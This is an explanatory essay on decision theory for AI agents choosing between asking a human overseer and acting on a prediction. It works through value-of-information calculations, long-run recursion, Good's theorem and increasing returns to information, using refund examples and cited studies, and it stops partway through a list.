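# Short-Sighted and Long-Run Value of Asking a Human Overseer

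## How an agent decides between asking and acting on a prediction

An AI agent makes many decisions that its instructions don't cover. For example, an assistant with access to a shop's accounts must decide which refunds to pay, which invoices to query and which complaints to pass on. The overseer, the human whose judgement the agent should follow, could settle any of these cases in a sentence. But each question takes the overseer's time and attention and delays the work, so an agent that asked about everything wouldn't save the overseer any trouble.

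Instead of asking, the agent can act on a prediction of what the overseer would say. A language model that has read the overseer's instructions and past choices can often make this prediction. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard method for deciding when the prediction is good enough. The agent estimates how much the overseer's reply would improve the decision, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. This method is sound for one isolated decision. What follows examines whether it leads an agent to ask too little when the agent faces many decisions under the same overseer.

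### The one-step rule

The calculation uses three quantities. The agent's belief is its probability distribution over what the overseer wants, which it updates after each answer. The query cost is the time, attention and delay that one question imposes on the overseer, measured in the same units as the losses from wrong decisions. The value of information is the expected improvement in decisions from learning something before deciding.

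*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) suggests a practical way to put an interruption and a botched refund on one scale. A manager who would pay a certain sum to avoid an administrative annoyance can subtract that sum from the result of any act that causes the annoyance. An overseer can price interruptions in the same way.

Write θ for what the overseer wants, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for the payoff of action a when θ is true. If the agent has to act now, the best payoff it can expect is

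V(b) = the maximum over actions a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

where the sum runs over all the possibilities θ. Now take a question q. Each possible answer y would change the belief from b to a new belief, written b|y, and the agent could then choose its best action afresh. The agent doesn't know which answer will come, but its belief implies a probability for each one. The value of information is the expected best payoff after the answer, minus the best payoff now:

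VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) · V(b|y) − V(b)

Here the sum runs over the possible answers. The one-step rule is to ask only if VoI(q) is greater than the query cost c.

The term P(y | q, b) in this formula is the agent's prediction of the overseer's answer, and the value of asking depends on it. If the agent could predict the answer with certainty, hearing it would not change the agent's belief, so asking would have no value.

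Raiffa and Schlaifer called this evaluation of an experiment before seeing its result "preposterior analysis". Their "expected value of sample information" is VoI(q), and subtracting the expected cost of the experiment gives their "expected net gain of sampling". Under the one-step rule, the agent asks when that net gain is positive. They also pointed out that a result has no value if it leaves the original choice unchanged, however surprising it is.

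Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, made a related point in the 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard objected to measuring information by probabilities alone, since such a measure gives the same weight to a stock market ruin and an unusual supper if the two are equally likely. In the paper's example, a company bids for a contract when its own cost lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. With no further information, the best bid brings an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost exactly before bidding would add 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, although the range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. The rival bid is worth more to know because the company can respond by bidding just under it or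 staying out, whereas knowing its own cost helps it much less in deciding what to bid.

### One decision, worked through

Suppose the agent has to decide whether to pay a refund, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the overseer would approve it. The penalty is 10 for paying a refund the overseer would have refused, or for withholding one the overseer would have approved. A right decision has no penalty. Asking the overseer has a penalty of 2, and the answer tells the agent which decision is right.

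- Paying without asking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1.
- Withholding without asking has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- After an answer the agent does the right thing in either case, so the expected loss from the decision is 0.

If the agent acts without asking, its lowest expected loss is 1. The overseer's answer would reduce that to 0, but asking adds a loss of 2. The one-step rule therefore has the agent pay the refund without asking, although about one in ten such decisions will be wrong.

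If the probability of approval is p and a wrong decision causes a loss L, a reliable answer is worth L times the smaller of p and 1 − p. With the figures above, the agent should ask only when p is between 20% and 80%. At p = 90%, it should ask only if L is greater than 20. The confidence an agent needs before acting without asking therefore depends on the loss from a wrong decision and the value of the overseer's time.

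Raiffa and Schlaifer also showed that information can be worth no more to a decision than the expected loss from acting now. Here that loss is 1, so for this refund alone no question costing 2 is worth asking, however the agent words it. Fallible answers are worth less. If the overseer's reply is right 95% of the time, its value drops from 1 to 0.5. At 90% it drops to zero, because even a "no" would only bring the agent to even odds, which give it no reason to change course.

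### From formula to working systems

To use the rule on real people, a system needs to estimate how they will respond. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) does this by training three neural networks. One predicts the correct label for a case, another predicts what the human would say about it, and a third predicts the correct label given the human's response. The system averages over the predicted responses and consults the human when expected utility after the query, minus the query's cost, is higher than expected utility without it. Wilder and colleagues tested the system on galaxy images that volunteers sort into five classes, and on tissue slides that pathologists check for the spread of breast cancer. They focused mainly on training the networks jointly with the decision to query. On the galaxy images, joint training reduced total loss (errors plus query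 costs) by 39% on average for the simplest networks and by about 9% for deeper ones.

Language models have since made it possible to skip the training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the one-step rule to a model as it comes, with prompts alone. Their agent works as follows:

1. The model reads the user's request and writes down a probability for each hypothesis about what the user wants. This is the belief.
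2. The model proposes a few closed questions. In a guessing game it proposes five, all answerable with yes or no, which keeps the set of possible replies small.
3. The program works out the payoff of the best action under the current belief.
4. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply if each hypothesis were true. Weighting these predictions by the belief gives the probability of each reply.
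5. For each possible reply, the program adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and has the model state its probabilities again. It computes the best payoff under the new belief, averages over the replies, and subtracts the payoff from step 3 and the query cost.
6. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it, takes in the real reply and returns to step 2. Otherwise it commits to an action. A cap on the number of questions also ends the exchange.

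Step 5 differs from the standard method because the model restates its probabilities for each imagined reply instead of updating them by Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs an agent might hold after an answer average out to its current belief, which guarantees that information never has negative value. Restated probabilities may not average out this way, so the guarantee doesn't hold. If the model tends to become too confident whichever reply it imagines, it will overestimate the value of asking.

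Dong and colleagues tested the method on two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four domains. The first two form a mixed version of Twenty Questions, in which the agent must either identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases from real doctor–patient conversations, for a reward of 10. In the third, the agent sees five of a user's past flight choices and must predict which of three new flights the user will prefer. The fourth is an online shop where the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the shopper's request. They compared the method with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when it judges a question necessary, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold.

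Two dialogues show how the rule can improve on a confidence threshold. In the medical dialogue, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the model was 90% confident in a diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. With a 90% threshold, the agent would have stopped there with the wrong answer. The value of information was still 0.70, so the agent kept asking, and by the thirteenth question it had reached the right diagnosis, constipation. In the animal game, the value of another question had fallen to the penalty by the eighth question, when the model was only 55% confident in its correct guess of an alpaca. With the threshold, the agent would have kept asking until the seventeenth question.

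The totals are more mixed. The published figures for the mixed game fit a score that combines ten animal games with one diagnosis, so 20 would be perfect before costs. With GPT-4.1 and a price of 0.01 per question, the one-step rule scored 14.14 against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Asking a fixed twenty questions about each animal did slightly better than either, at 14.40. At a price of 0.05 the rule led with 9.07, ahead of 8.30 for the best fixed number. For Gemini, Dong and colleagues varied the price more widely:

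| Price of a question | One-step rule | Best tuned alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

The paper counts 18 of 20 conditions in which the rule matches or beats the best tuned alternative, which seems generous. The rule loses twice in the table and narrowly to asking a fixed twenty questions. In the shop with GPT-4.1, never asking also beat it at a penalty of 0.05 per question (0.54 against 0.52). For Gemini on the same mixed game, a separate set of results gives the rule a lead of 0.26 at that penalty, where the table has 1.36. Still, unlike the thresholds, the rule needed no tuning for each task and penalty. In the flight task with GPT-4.1, it also scored 0.35 after an average of 1.5 questions, while the best fixed number, three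 or four, scored 0.32.

The losses came from asking too much in one case and too little in the other. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the agent still asked. Accurate beliefs would prevent this loss on average, because the agent asks only when it expects the benefit to exceed the penalty. The likely cause is the model's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found to be poorly calibrated for diagnosis, though reasonable for animals. With a penalty of 0.01, GPT-4.1 stopped too soon. It asked about 12 questions per animal and named 76% correctly, while asking twenty raised accuracy to 87%, a gain that more than offset the added penalty. Inaccurate probabilities could explain this too, but so could the rule itself, which evaluates only one question ahead.

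### What the rule leaves out

The formula covers only the present decision. If the shop's agent sees refund requests every day, the overseer's verdict on today's case may settle some of tomorrow's, but the one-step rule gives this no weight. The systems above don't account for it either. Wilder and colleagues use trained networks to estimate the value of each query, but an answer about one galaxy isn't used in the prediction for the next. In the method of Dong and colleagues, the dialogue ends when the agent commits to an action, and the objective is the payoff of that action minus a penalty for the questions that led to it. If a traveller explains that they dislike early departures, the objective doesn't count how that answer could help with their next booking.

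The rule also values each question as if the agent had to act immediately after the reply, so it misses cases where answers are worth more together than separately. In the bidding problem that Howard and Matheson reprinted, knowing both the company's cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values (1/96 and 27/96, or 28/96). The older theory did not have this restriction. An experiment in Raiffa and Schlaifer's sense can be a sample of any size, so one can compute the net gain of asking twenty questions together. Evaluating one question at a time is largely a way to limit computation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which presents another agent of this kind, describes exact planning over the whole interaction as intractable and uses limited lookahead instead. That agent does value what it might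 learn by acting, in settings where the user can correct it afterwards.

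## What an answer is worth to later decisions

Suppose the refund decision from the worked example comes up every day. The overseer has one policy for all refunds of this kind, and the agent is 90% confident that the policy is to approve them. A wrong decision still means a loss of 10, and a question means a loss of 2. If the agent approves every refund without asking, its expected loss is 1 per decision, or 100 over a hundred decisions. If it asks on the first day, it loses 2 and makes no mistakes afterwards. The expected losses are equal after two decisions, and asking has the lower total from the third.

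The figure of 100 is an average of two very different outcomes. Because one policy covers every case, the agent is either right every time or wrong every time, so it has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 1,000. If nobody comments on the refunds it pays, an agent following the one-step rule decides not to ask on all hundred days, because it starts each day with the same 90% belief and does the same calculation.

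### The long-run problem as a recursion

To price a question properly, the agent has to compare asking now with acting now and choosing well afterwards, which may include asking tomorrow. A recursion makes this comparison by defining the value of n decisions in terms of the value of n − 1. The notation is that of the one-step rule, with two additions:

- W(n, b) is the highest total payoff the agent can expect from n remaining decisions if it starts them with belief b, after subtracting the cost of any questions. With no decisions left, W(0, b) = 0.
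- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a payoff at the next decision counts compared with the same payoff now. With γ = 1, all decisions count equally.

Before each decision the agent may put one question to the overseer. If it acts without asking, it gets the best payoff available under its current belief and takes that belief into the next decision:

Act = V(b) + γ · W(n − 1, b)

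If it asks question q, it pays c, hears some answer y, and makes both the present decision and the later ones with the updated belief b|y:

Ask(q) = −c + Σ P(y | q, b) · [V(b|y) + γ · W(n − 1, b|y)]

W(n, b) is then the value of Act or of Ask(q) for the best question q, whichever is higher. The agent can compute these values backwards from the last decision.

A problem of this form is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), because the agent can't observe what matters and has to act on a belief about it. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version for assistants that can stay silent, ask, suggest or act. In that version, the value of staying silent includes the option of stepping in later. W(n − 1, b) has the same role here, since an agent that acts today can still ask tomorrow. The paper also warns that a discount factor means little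 without the real time between decisions. For an agent that makes a hundred decisions a day, a factor of 0.99 per decision reduces the weight of an outcome one day later to about 37%.

Subtracting Act from Ask(q) gives the long-run value of the question:

Ask(q) − Act = VoI(q) − c + γ · F(q)

F(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) · W(n − 1, b|y) − W(n − 1, b)

Dong and colleagues have their agent compute the net value VoI(q) − c. The future gain, F(q), is the expected increase in the value of all later decisions when the agent starts them with the better belief. When only one decision remains, F(q) is zero and the one-step rule is exactly right.

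For the daily refunds, with γ = 1, the recursion gives these expected losses:

| Decisions left | Never ask | Ask now | Act now, then choose optimally | Advantage of asking now over acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With a hundred decisions left, asking now is only 1 better than acting now, because an agent that acts today and asks tomorrow loses just one day's benefit. The one-step rule leads to a loss of 98 because the agent puts off asking every day and so never asks.

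The single-question rule is a simpler calculation that avoids the recursion. It counts an answer's benefit to all later decisions but assumes that the agent will ask nothing else. In the table, it compares "Ask now" with "Never ask", which gives the question a value of 98, compared with 1 under the recursion. Both calculations favour asking from the third decision onwards, so using the simpler rule does no harm for these refunds.

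Only heavy discounting reverses the result. If the refunds continue forever, never asking has an expected loss of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is more than the query cost of 2 whenever γ is above one half.

### Why a better belief can't lower future value

In the refund example, the future gain was positive. It is never negative if the agent learns nothing from acting and a few other conditions hold. The proof has four steps.

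1. Take any complete plan for the remaining decisions, one that fixes what the agent will ask and do after every possible run of answers. If the truth is θ, the plan has some expected total payoff u(θ). An agent with belief b therefore expects Σ b(θ) · u(θ) from it, and this quantity changes in a straight line as b changes.
2. W(n − 1, b) is the payoff of the best plan for belief b. On a graph, it is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, one for each plan.
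3. An upper edge of this kind is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or stays straight. Its height at an average of several beliefs is therefore never more than the average of its heights at those beliefs.
4. Since beliefs updated by Bayes' rule average out to the present belief b, the average of W(n − 1, b|y) over the possible answers is at least W(n − 1, b). This means that F(q) is zero or more.

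The fallible overseer from the worked example, whose replies are right 95% of the time, illustrates the averaging in step 4. An agent that is 90% confident of approval expects to hear "yes" with probability 0.86, which would raise its confidence to 99.4%. It expects "no" with probability 0.14, which would lower it to 32.1%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new beliefs average to 90%. An answer from this overseer only halves the expected loss per decision, so the agent needs four decisions instead of two to make up for what it loses by asking a single question.

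The result also follows without a graph, because an agent that has heard the answer can still follow whatever plan it would have followed without it. Having the answer only adds options. The gain is zero if the same plan would be best whatever the overseer replied.

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof for a single decision in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets it out line by line. An agent that sees the evidence first can pick the best act for each possible result, while an agent that doesn't must pick one act for all of them. A sum of separate maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, so free evidence can't lower expected payoff. If "act" means a complete plan for all later decisions, Good's inequality gives F(q) ≥ 0 directly. Good assumed that the evidence is free. Asking the question here isn't free, but c has its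 own term and is not part of the future gain.

Others reached this result before Good. Torsell lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by Leonard Savage.

The result follows from the formula for Ask(q) − Act. If VoI(q) is greater than c, adding a future gain of zero or more leaves the total positive. So the optimal agent asks something at every belief where an agent following the one-step rule would ask. It also asks in some cases where that agent would act, such as on the first day of the refunds. Allowing several questions before each decision doesn't change this, because an agent that has just heard an answer can still act at once.

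Engineers have proved the same thing for sensors. In *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing*, Krishnamurthy (2017) considers a system that repeatedly chooses between an accurate sensor and a cruder one. Wherever the accurate sensor has the lower immediate cost, it is also the optimal choice in the long run. In one example, the system chooses between taking a measurement at a cost and predicting without one, much like the choice between asking and acting on a prediction. Krishnamurthy stresses that the result is useful in practice because the short-sighted policy is trivial to compute and gives a lower bound on the optimal policy, which is intractable in general.

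The theorem also covers some cases where acting does teach the agent something. It relies on an ordering of information sources that David Blackwell introduced in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and extended in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). One source ranks above another if adding random noise to its output could reproduce the other's output. Every decision-maker, whatever their aims, then does at least as well with the higher source. For example, customers might sometimes complain about a wrongly refused refund. The argument for asking still holds if their complaints are only a noisier version of what the overseer would have said. *Convex Stochastic Dominance in Bayesian Localization, Filtering and Controlled Sensing POMDPs* (2019) derives the same lower bound from a different condition, which holds for some pairs of sensors that Blackwell's ordering can't rank.

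### What the proof assumes

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an online essay, calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. A simple counterexample is an agent planning a surprise party for its overseer, since asking about the party would spoil it. For an agent with many decisions ahead, the result depends on five premises:

- **Acting is uninformative.** The formula for Act carries the belief b forward unchanged. If the overseer corrects the agent after it acts, the agent may learn for free what it would have paid to ask.
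- **The overseer is stable and unaffected by questions.** The same θ has to govern today's decision and the later ones, and asking must not alter what the overseer wants or which cases arise.
- **Questions are unlimited.** The agent can ask again tomorrow at the same price. Under a fixed budget, a question today would use up one that might be worth more later.
- **The agent remembers the answers.** If it loses the answer when a session ends, b|y reverts to b and the future gain disappears.
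- **The agent's model is correct.** The proof uses the agent's own probabilities for the answers and for what they would imply. It also assumes that the agent finds the best action for each belief.

The requirement to find the best action is hard for language models to meet because they choose among a handful of candidate actions that they generate themselves. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes a proof that, in this setting, asking a question is worth at least as much as acting immediately, before subtracting the burden of asking, as long as the agent considers enough candidates. With too few, an agent could get a useful answer and still choose a worse action than it would have without asking. Deployed agents often violate one or more of the five premises, and in some of those cases looking ahead is a reason to ask fewer questions.

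### How far an answer carries over

An answer doesn't gain value for later decisions just because the decisions repeat. Hosiasson's 1931 argument concerned a series of bets in which the bettor learns something extra about each one. Torsell illustrates it with coins drawn from a bag, where each coin's colour indicates its bias. Suppose that 40% of the coins are red and land heads 80% of the time, and the rest are blue and land heads 30% of the time. A bettor who can't see the colours will be right half the time, while one who can see them will guess heads for red and tails for blue and be right 74% of the time. This advantage grows with every toss, but only because the bettor looks at every coin. One coin's colour doesn't help with the next, so if the bettor had to pay for each look, the one-step rule would value it correctly.

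The overseer's policy on refunds is at the opposite extreme, since one answer settles every later case. Most answers fall somewhere in between. The carry-over of an answer is the probability that it also settles a given later case. If the carry-over is k and n decisions remain, including the present one, the answer saves VoI(q) now and an expected k · VoI(q) at each of the n − 1 later decisions. Compared with never asking, the question is worth its cost when

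k > (c / VoI(q) − 1) / (n − 1)

For the refunds, c / VoI(q) is 2. With 100 decisions, k has to be greater than 1/99, or about 1%. An answer that helps with only one or two of the next hundred cases is therefore worth an interruption that costs twice as much as the answer saves today. The table shows how the minimum changes with the query cost and the number of decisions:

| Query cost | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
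|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 20 | Never worth asking | 19% | 1.9% |

These thresholds come from the single-question rule, so they overstate the value of an answer if the agent is going to ask about the later cases anyway. They also depend on the agent knowing which later cases an answer settles. If it applied a ruling on damaged goods to customers who simply changed their minds, it would make new errors.

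Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, derive a similar condition for agents that book travel, shop and schedule for the same user. They count only future tasks. If a preference brings the same gain each time the agent uses it, asking is worthwhile when the expected number of relevant future tasks exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the gain per use. In their example, asking which seat a traveller prefers carries a penalty of 0.15 and the answer gains 0.05 per flight, so asking is worthwhile if the agent expects more than three later flights. An agent that values only the current task would never ask, however often the user flew.

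To find out how common such preferences are, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of synthetic users. Each has 27 attributes, and about half of them are initially hidden from the agent. Over 20 tasks, the researchers identified 576 missing preferences that were worth asking about and fitted the budget for questions. For 198 of these (34%), no single task justified asking, but the combined value across tasks did. Over 10 tasks the share was 21%, in line with the formula. An agent that valued only the current task acquired 5.1% of the 198, and only because other answers had changed what those preferences were worth to it. A method that estimated reuse across future tasks acquired 80.3%.

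Among the 120 users with at least one such preference, the method that counted reuse also had a net result 0.263 higher over 20 tasks, each worth at most 1. The gain is modest, and the 34% share depends on the penalties for asking and the task frequencies that the researchers chose for the benchmark. But the experiment confirms that the one-step rule can miss a large class of worthwhile questions when the penalty for asking is moderate and each answer helps a little in many tasks.

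### Why questions belong at the start

If a question is worth asking, the agent should usually ask it early. Suppose an agent plans to act ten times and then ask. If it asks before the first decision instead, it incurs the same query cost and has the same information for every decision from the eleventh onwards. It can also use the answer in the first ten decisions, which by Good's result can't make them worse. The argument still holds under discounting when stakes are constant, because delaying the question discounts both the query cost and the larger benefit that made the question worth asking.

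Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) use similar reasoning in *Active Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options and must pay a fee to see how well each choice turned out. An agent that doesn't pay has the same information at the next step and fewer steps left in which to use it, so the value of information can only have fallen. They conclude that the optimal strategy is to pay at every step up to some point and never again.

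The same pattern appears when an answer settles only some later cases. Suppose there are 100 refund decisions and each answer has an independent 5% chance of settling any given later case. Never asking has an expected loss of 100, and asking once lowers it only to 96. Asking about every unsettled case at first and then stopping at the best point lowers it to about 63. That point comes after about 22 questions, roughly 40 decisions in, when too few decisions remain for another answer to reduce the total expected loss.

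"Early" means no later than the first decision that the answer could improve. Wang and colleagues computed an ideal schedule of questions for each synthetic user, using full knowledge of the user's preferences and future tasks. None of the 198 preferences had a question scheduled before the task that first used it. The program broke ties in favour of waiting, so this shows only that asking sooner wasn't necessary. The agent that valued only the current task set the answer's value too low, since it declined to ask even when a relevant task arrived.

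The case for asking first also depends on constant stakes. If the agent doesn't know whether a high-stakes decision will ever come up, waiting can reveal whether it needs the answer, and the question might never be worth asking. An agent that handles the same kind of refund every day already knows it will need the answer, so it learns nothing by waiting. Waiting can do much more damage within a single long task, because later steps build on earlier ones. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), agents that received a missing goal a tenth of the way through a task had a 78% chance of succeeding in at least one of three attempts, compared with 50% when they received it three tenths of the way through and 40% when they received no clarification.

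### Asking too little without asking fewer questions

The proof concerns what the agent should do at a given belief. It doesn't imply that a short-sighted agent asks fewer questions in total, because the agent's choices affect which beliefs it holds later. An agent that passes up an informative question doesn't learn the answer, and may then have to ask about many later cases one at a time.

Suppose a wrong refund costs 30 instead of 10, so that acting on a 90% belief has an expected loss of 3. The agent can ask the overseer either of two questions, at a cost of 2 each. Asking whether to pay today's refund settles today's case but doesn't help with any other. Asking for the general policy helps with every refund but leaves a little doubt about how the policy applies, with an expected loss of 0.1 per case. For today's decision alone, the question about today's refund is worth 3 and the question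 about the policy is worth 2.9. An agent that follows the one-step rule therefore asks about today's refund. It faces the same choice each day, so over 100 decisions it asks 100 questions, at a total cost of 200. An agent that looks ahead asks for the policy once, on the first day, for a total expected cost of 2 + 100 × 0.1 = 12.

Both agents ask on the first day, as the proof requires, but the short-sighted one goes on to interrupt the overseer a hundred times as often. Asking more questions is therefore poor evidence that an agent is looking further ahead. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the ideal schedule acquired 44.9% of the 198 preferences that depended on reuse, while their own method acquired 80.3%. But the preferences the ideal schedule acquired improved users' results more, by 0.369 per user against 0.307 before any deduction for asking.

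## When one answer is worth nothing and several are worth a lot

In the refund examples, counting later decisions was enough to correct the one-step rule, because an answer that saves a little today saves a lot over a hundred days. This correction fails when a single answer can't change what the agent does, because that answer saves nothing on any of those days. Yet two or three answers of the same kind may together be well worth asking for.

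Suppose the shop's agent must decide how to handle missing parcels. It can refund the customer (option A) or send a replacement (option B). The overseer has one policy for all such cases, and the agent is 80% sure it is option A. As before, a wrong decision loses 10 and a question loses 2. But this overseer replies in a hurry, and each answer is right only 70% of the time. The errors are independent, so each answer is new evidence.

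An answer of "A" would raise the agent's confidence in option A from 80% to 90%, and an answer of "B" would lower it to 63%. The agent chooses option A in both cases, so one answer is worth exactly 0. Two answers of "B" would lower its confidence to 42% and reverse the choice, which the agent expects to happen 17% of the time. The switch corrects a mistake in 9.8% of all cases and introduces one in 7.2%, so two answers raise the chance of being right by 2.6 points, to 82.6%.

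That gain saves 0.26 per decision. How soon the agent recovers the cost of asking depends on its plan:

| Plan | Expected query cost | Chance of being right | Pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one question | 2 | 80% | Never |
| Ask two questions together | 4 | 82.6% | 16th decision |
| Ask a second question only if the first answer is "B" | 2.76 | 82.6% | 11th decision |
| Keep asking until "A" leads by one answer or "B" leads by four | 5.51 | 90% | 6th decision |

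The single-question rule evaluates only the first of these plans, so an agent following it never asks, however long the horizon. Over 100 decisions, an agent that always chooses option A has an expected loss of 200. If it asked until "A" led by four answers or "B" led by eight, it would ask about 12 questions on average and have an expected loss of about 31, including the loss from asking. The full recursion finds plans like this because it includes the option of asking again when it values later decisions.

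When there are two options, a single answer that is right with probability r is worthless if the agent is already at least r sure of its choice, because the answer can't reverse that choice. With answers that are 70% reliable, an agent that is 90% sure needs three contrary answers in a row before it changes its mind, and one that is 99% sure needs six. The better an agent predicts its overseer, the more often a single fallible answer will look worthless.

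Assuming independent errors is optimistic when there is only one overseer. Someone who misreads a question once will probably misread it again, and if all twelve answers shared the same error, they would be worth no more than a single answer, which is worth nothing here. The agent can make the errors more independent by asking about different cases that are relevant to the same policy.

### Increasing returns to information

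Economists call this pattern a nonconcavity in the value of information. Most goods have diminishing returns, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information adds nothing. If a larger amount is worth something, returns must increase somewhere in between.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why a single answer can be worth nothing. When an agent has finitely many actions, each action is best over a region of beliefs. If the agent's belief lies inside such a region, information that moves it only slightly doesn't change the action. In the parcel example, the region for option A runs from 50% to 100%, and one answer can't move the agent from 80% to below 50%.

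Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extended the theorem and examined when it fails. The theorem requires the signal to become more informative smoothly, starting from no information, and the agent's best action to change continuously with its belief near its initial belief. The first requirement fails for a source that rarely responds but is conclusive when it does. The second fails for an agent that is exactly undecided between two options, since even weak evidence gives it a reason to prefer one.

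An overseer could be a source of this second kind. Suppose they usually reply "no view", but 5% of the time they look up the written policy and report it correctly. An answer from this overseer raises the agent's chance of being right by one percentage point, because the agent is mistaken 20% of the time and the answer exposes a mistake 5% of the time. Asking is worthwhile from the 21st decision, and the single-question rule gives the correct value. On average, this answer reduces uncertainty (Shannon entropy) less than half as much as the hurried one, even though the hurried one is worth nothing.

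Whitmeyer generalizes the comparison. When an agent receives information in the form most useful for its decision, even a very small amount has positive value, and returns never increase as the amount grows. The same small amount in the least useful form is worthless for almost every starting belief. An agent that can choose its questions can therefore avoid part of the problem by asking questions that might produce a decisive reply, such as whether a written policy exists.

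When answers are weak, returns typically rise and later fall. Chade and Schlee constructed a case in which every extra observation is worth more than the last, but it requires payoffs without an upper limit. They also cite a proof by Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith that the value of an extra observation eventually declines if there are finitely many actions and possibilities. For the missing parcels, the figures are:

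| Answers bought together | Chance of being right | Average gain per answer | Pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0 | Never |
| 2 | 82.6% | 1.30 points | 16th decision |
| 3 | 84.7% | 1.57 points | 13th decision |
| 4 | 86.3% | 1.58 points | 13th decision |
| 5 | 88.1% | 1.62 points | 13th decision |
| 6 | 89.2% | 1.54 points | 13th decision |
| 8 | 91.5% | 1.44 points | 14th decision |

In *Optimal Learning*, Powell and Ryzhov (2018) call this shape an S-curve. They compare it to judging a new player by whether the team wins its next match, which reveals almost nothing about the player. Results that can take only two values don't always produce an S-curve, although Powell and Ryzhov write that they do. In the refund example, where the yes-or-no answers were 95% reliable, the first answer was worth more than the second.

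Increasing returns also affect how an agent should spread its questions. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies how to find the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. When there are many identical alternatives, ignoring some completely is often better than measuring all of them equally. Powell and Ryzhov illustrate this with a budget of 50 measurements. If measurements are accurate, measuring each of 50 alternatives once works best, but at the highest noise level they show, it is better to measure only eight, chosen arbitrarily.

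The same arithmetic applies to an overseer's time. Suppose the agent can ask the overseer ten questions and has ten unrelated policies to learn, each like the one for missing parcels. It gains nothing by asking one question about each policy, but if it asks five about each of two policies, its chance of being right rises by 8.1 points on both, although it learns nothing about the other eight.

### Valuing several answers together

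To correct the calculation, an agent has to value sets or sequences of answers. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so doing this exactly is impractical for long sequences, and researchers have proposed several approximations.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, designed one for medical diagnosis. They pointed out that the usual procedure contradicts itself, since it values each test as if the doctor would act straight after the result, and then considers another test anyway. Their alternative has four steps:

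1. Compute the value of each test by itself, minus its cost. If any result is positive, carry out the best test.
2. Otherwise, rank the tests by this net value.
3. Compute the net value of the first two tests together, then the first three, and so on down the ranking.
4. If any of these sets is worth more than it costs, carry out the first test and start again with the new belief.

With 20 tests, step 3 considers at most 20 sets instead of every possible sequence. But a set of 20 yes-or-no tests still has over a million possible combinations of results. Heckerman and colleagues avoid listing them by converting each result into a weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more likely the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. They add these weights, and the decision changes when the sum passes a threshold. If the results are independent once the truth is fixed, the sum of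 many weights is approximately normal, so the program can look up the chance of passing the threshold in a standard table.

In the parcel example, this approximation gives a gain of 8.4 points from five answers, compared with the exact figure of 8.1. Even for two answers, it gives 2.8 instead of 2.6. An agent with many decisions ahead can multiply the gain by the number of decisions before subtracting the query costs.

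When each answer is worth 0 on its own, the ranking in step 2 depends only on cost, so it puts the lowest-cost question first even if that question is barely informative. Ranking questions by how much they reduce uncertainty would avoid this.

Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, use simulation instead. Their test case was Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify images of galaxies. A system had to decide how many volunteers to consult about each image before classifying it. Its model was 88% accurate without any votes and 98% accurate with many. A method that considered only the next volunteer did no better than one that consulted nobody, because no single vote could change the system's initial classification. This is the parcel problem in real data, and it arose even though each image involved only one decision.

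To value a long run of votes, their method repeats the following steps many times:

1. Starting from the current belief, simulate votes one after another until no more are available.
2. Draw a "true" classification at random from the belief at the end of the run, when the evidence is most complete.
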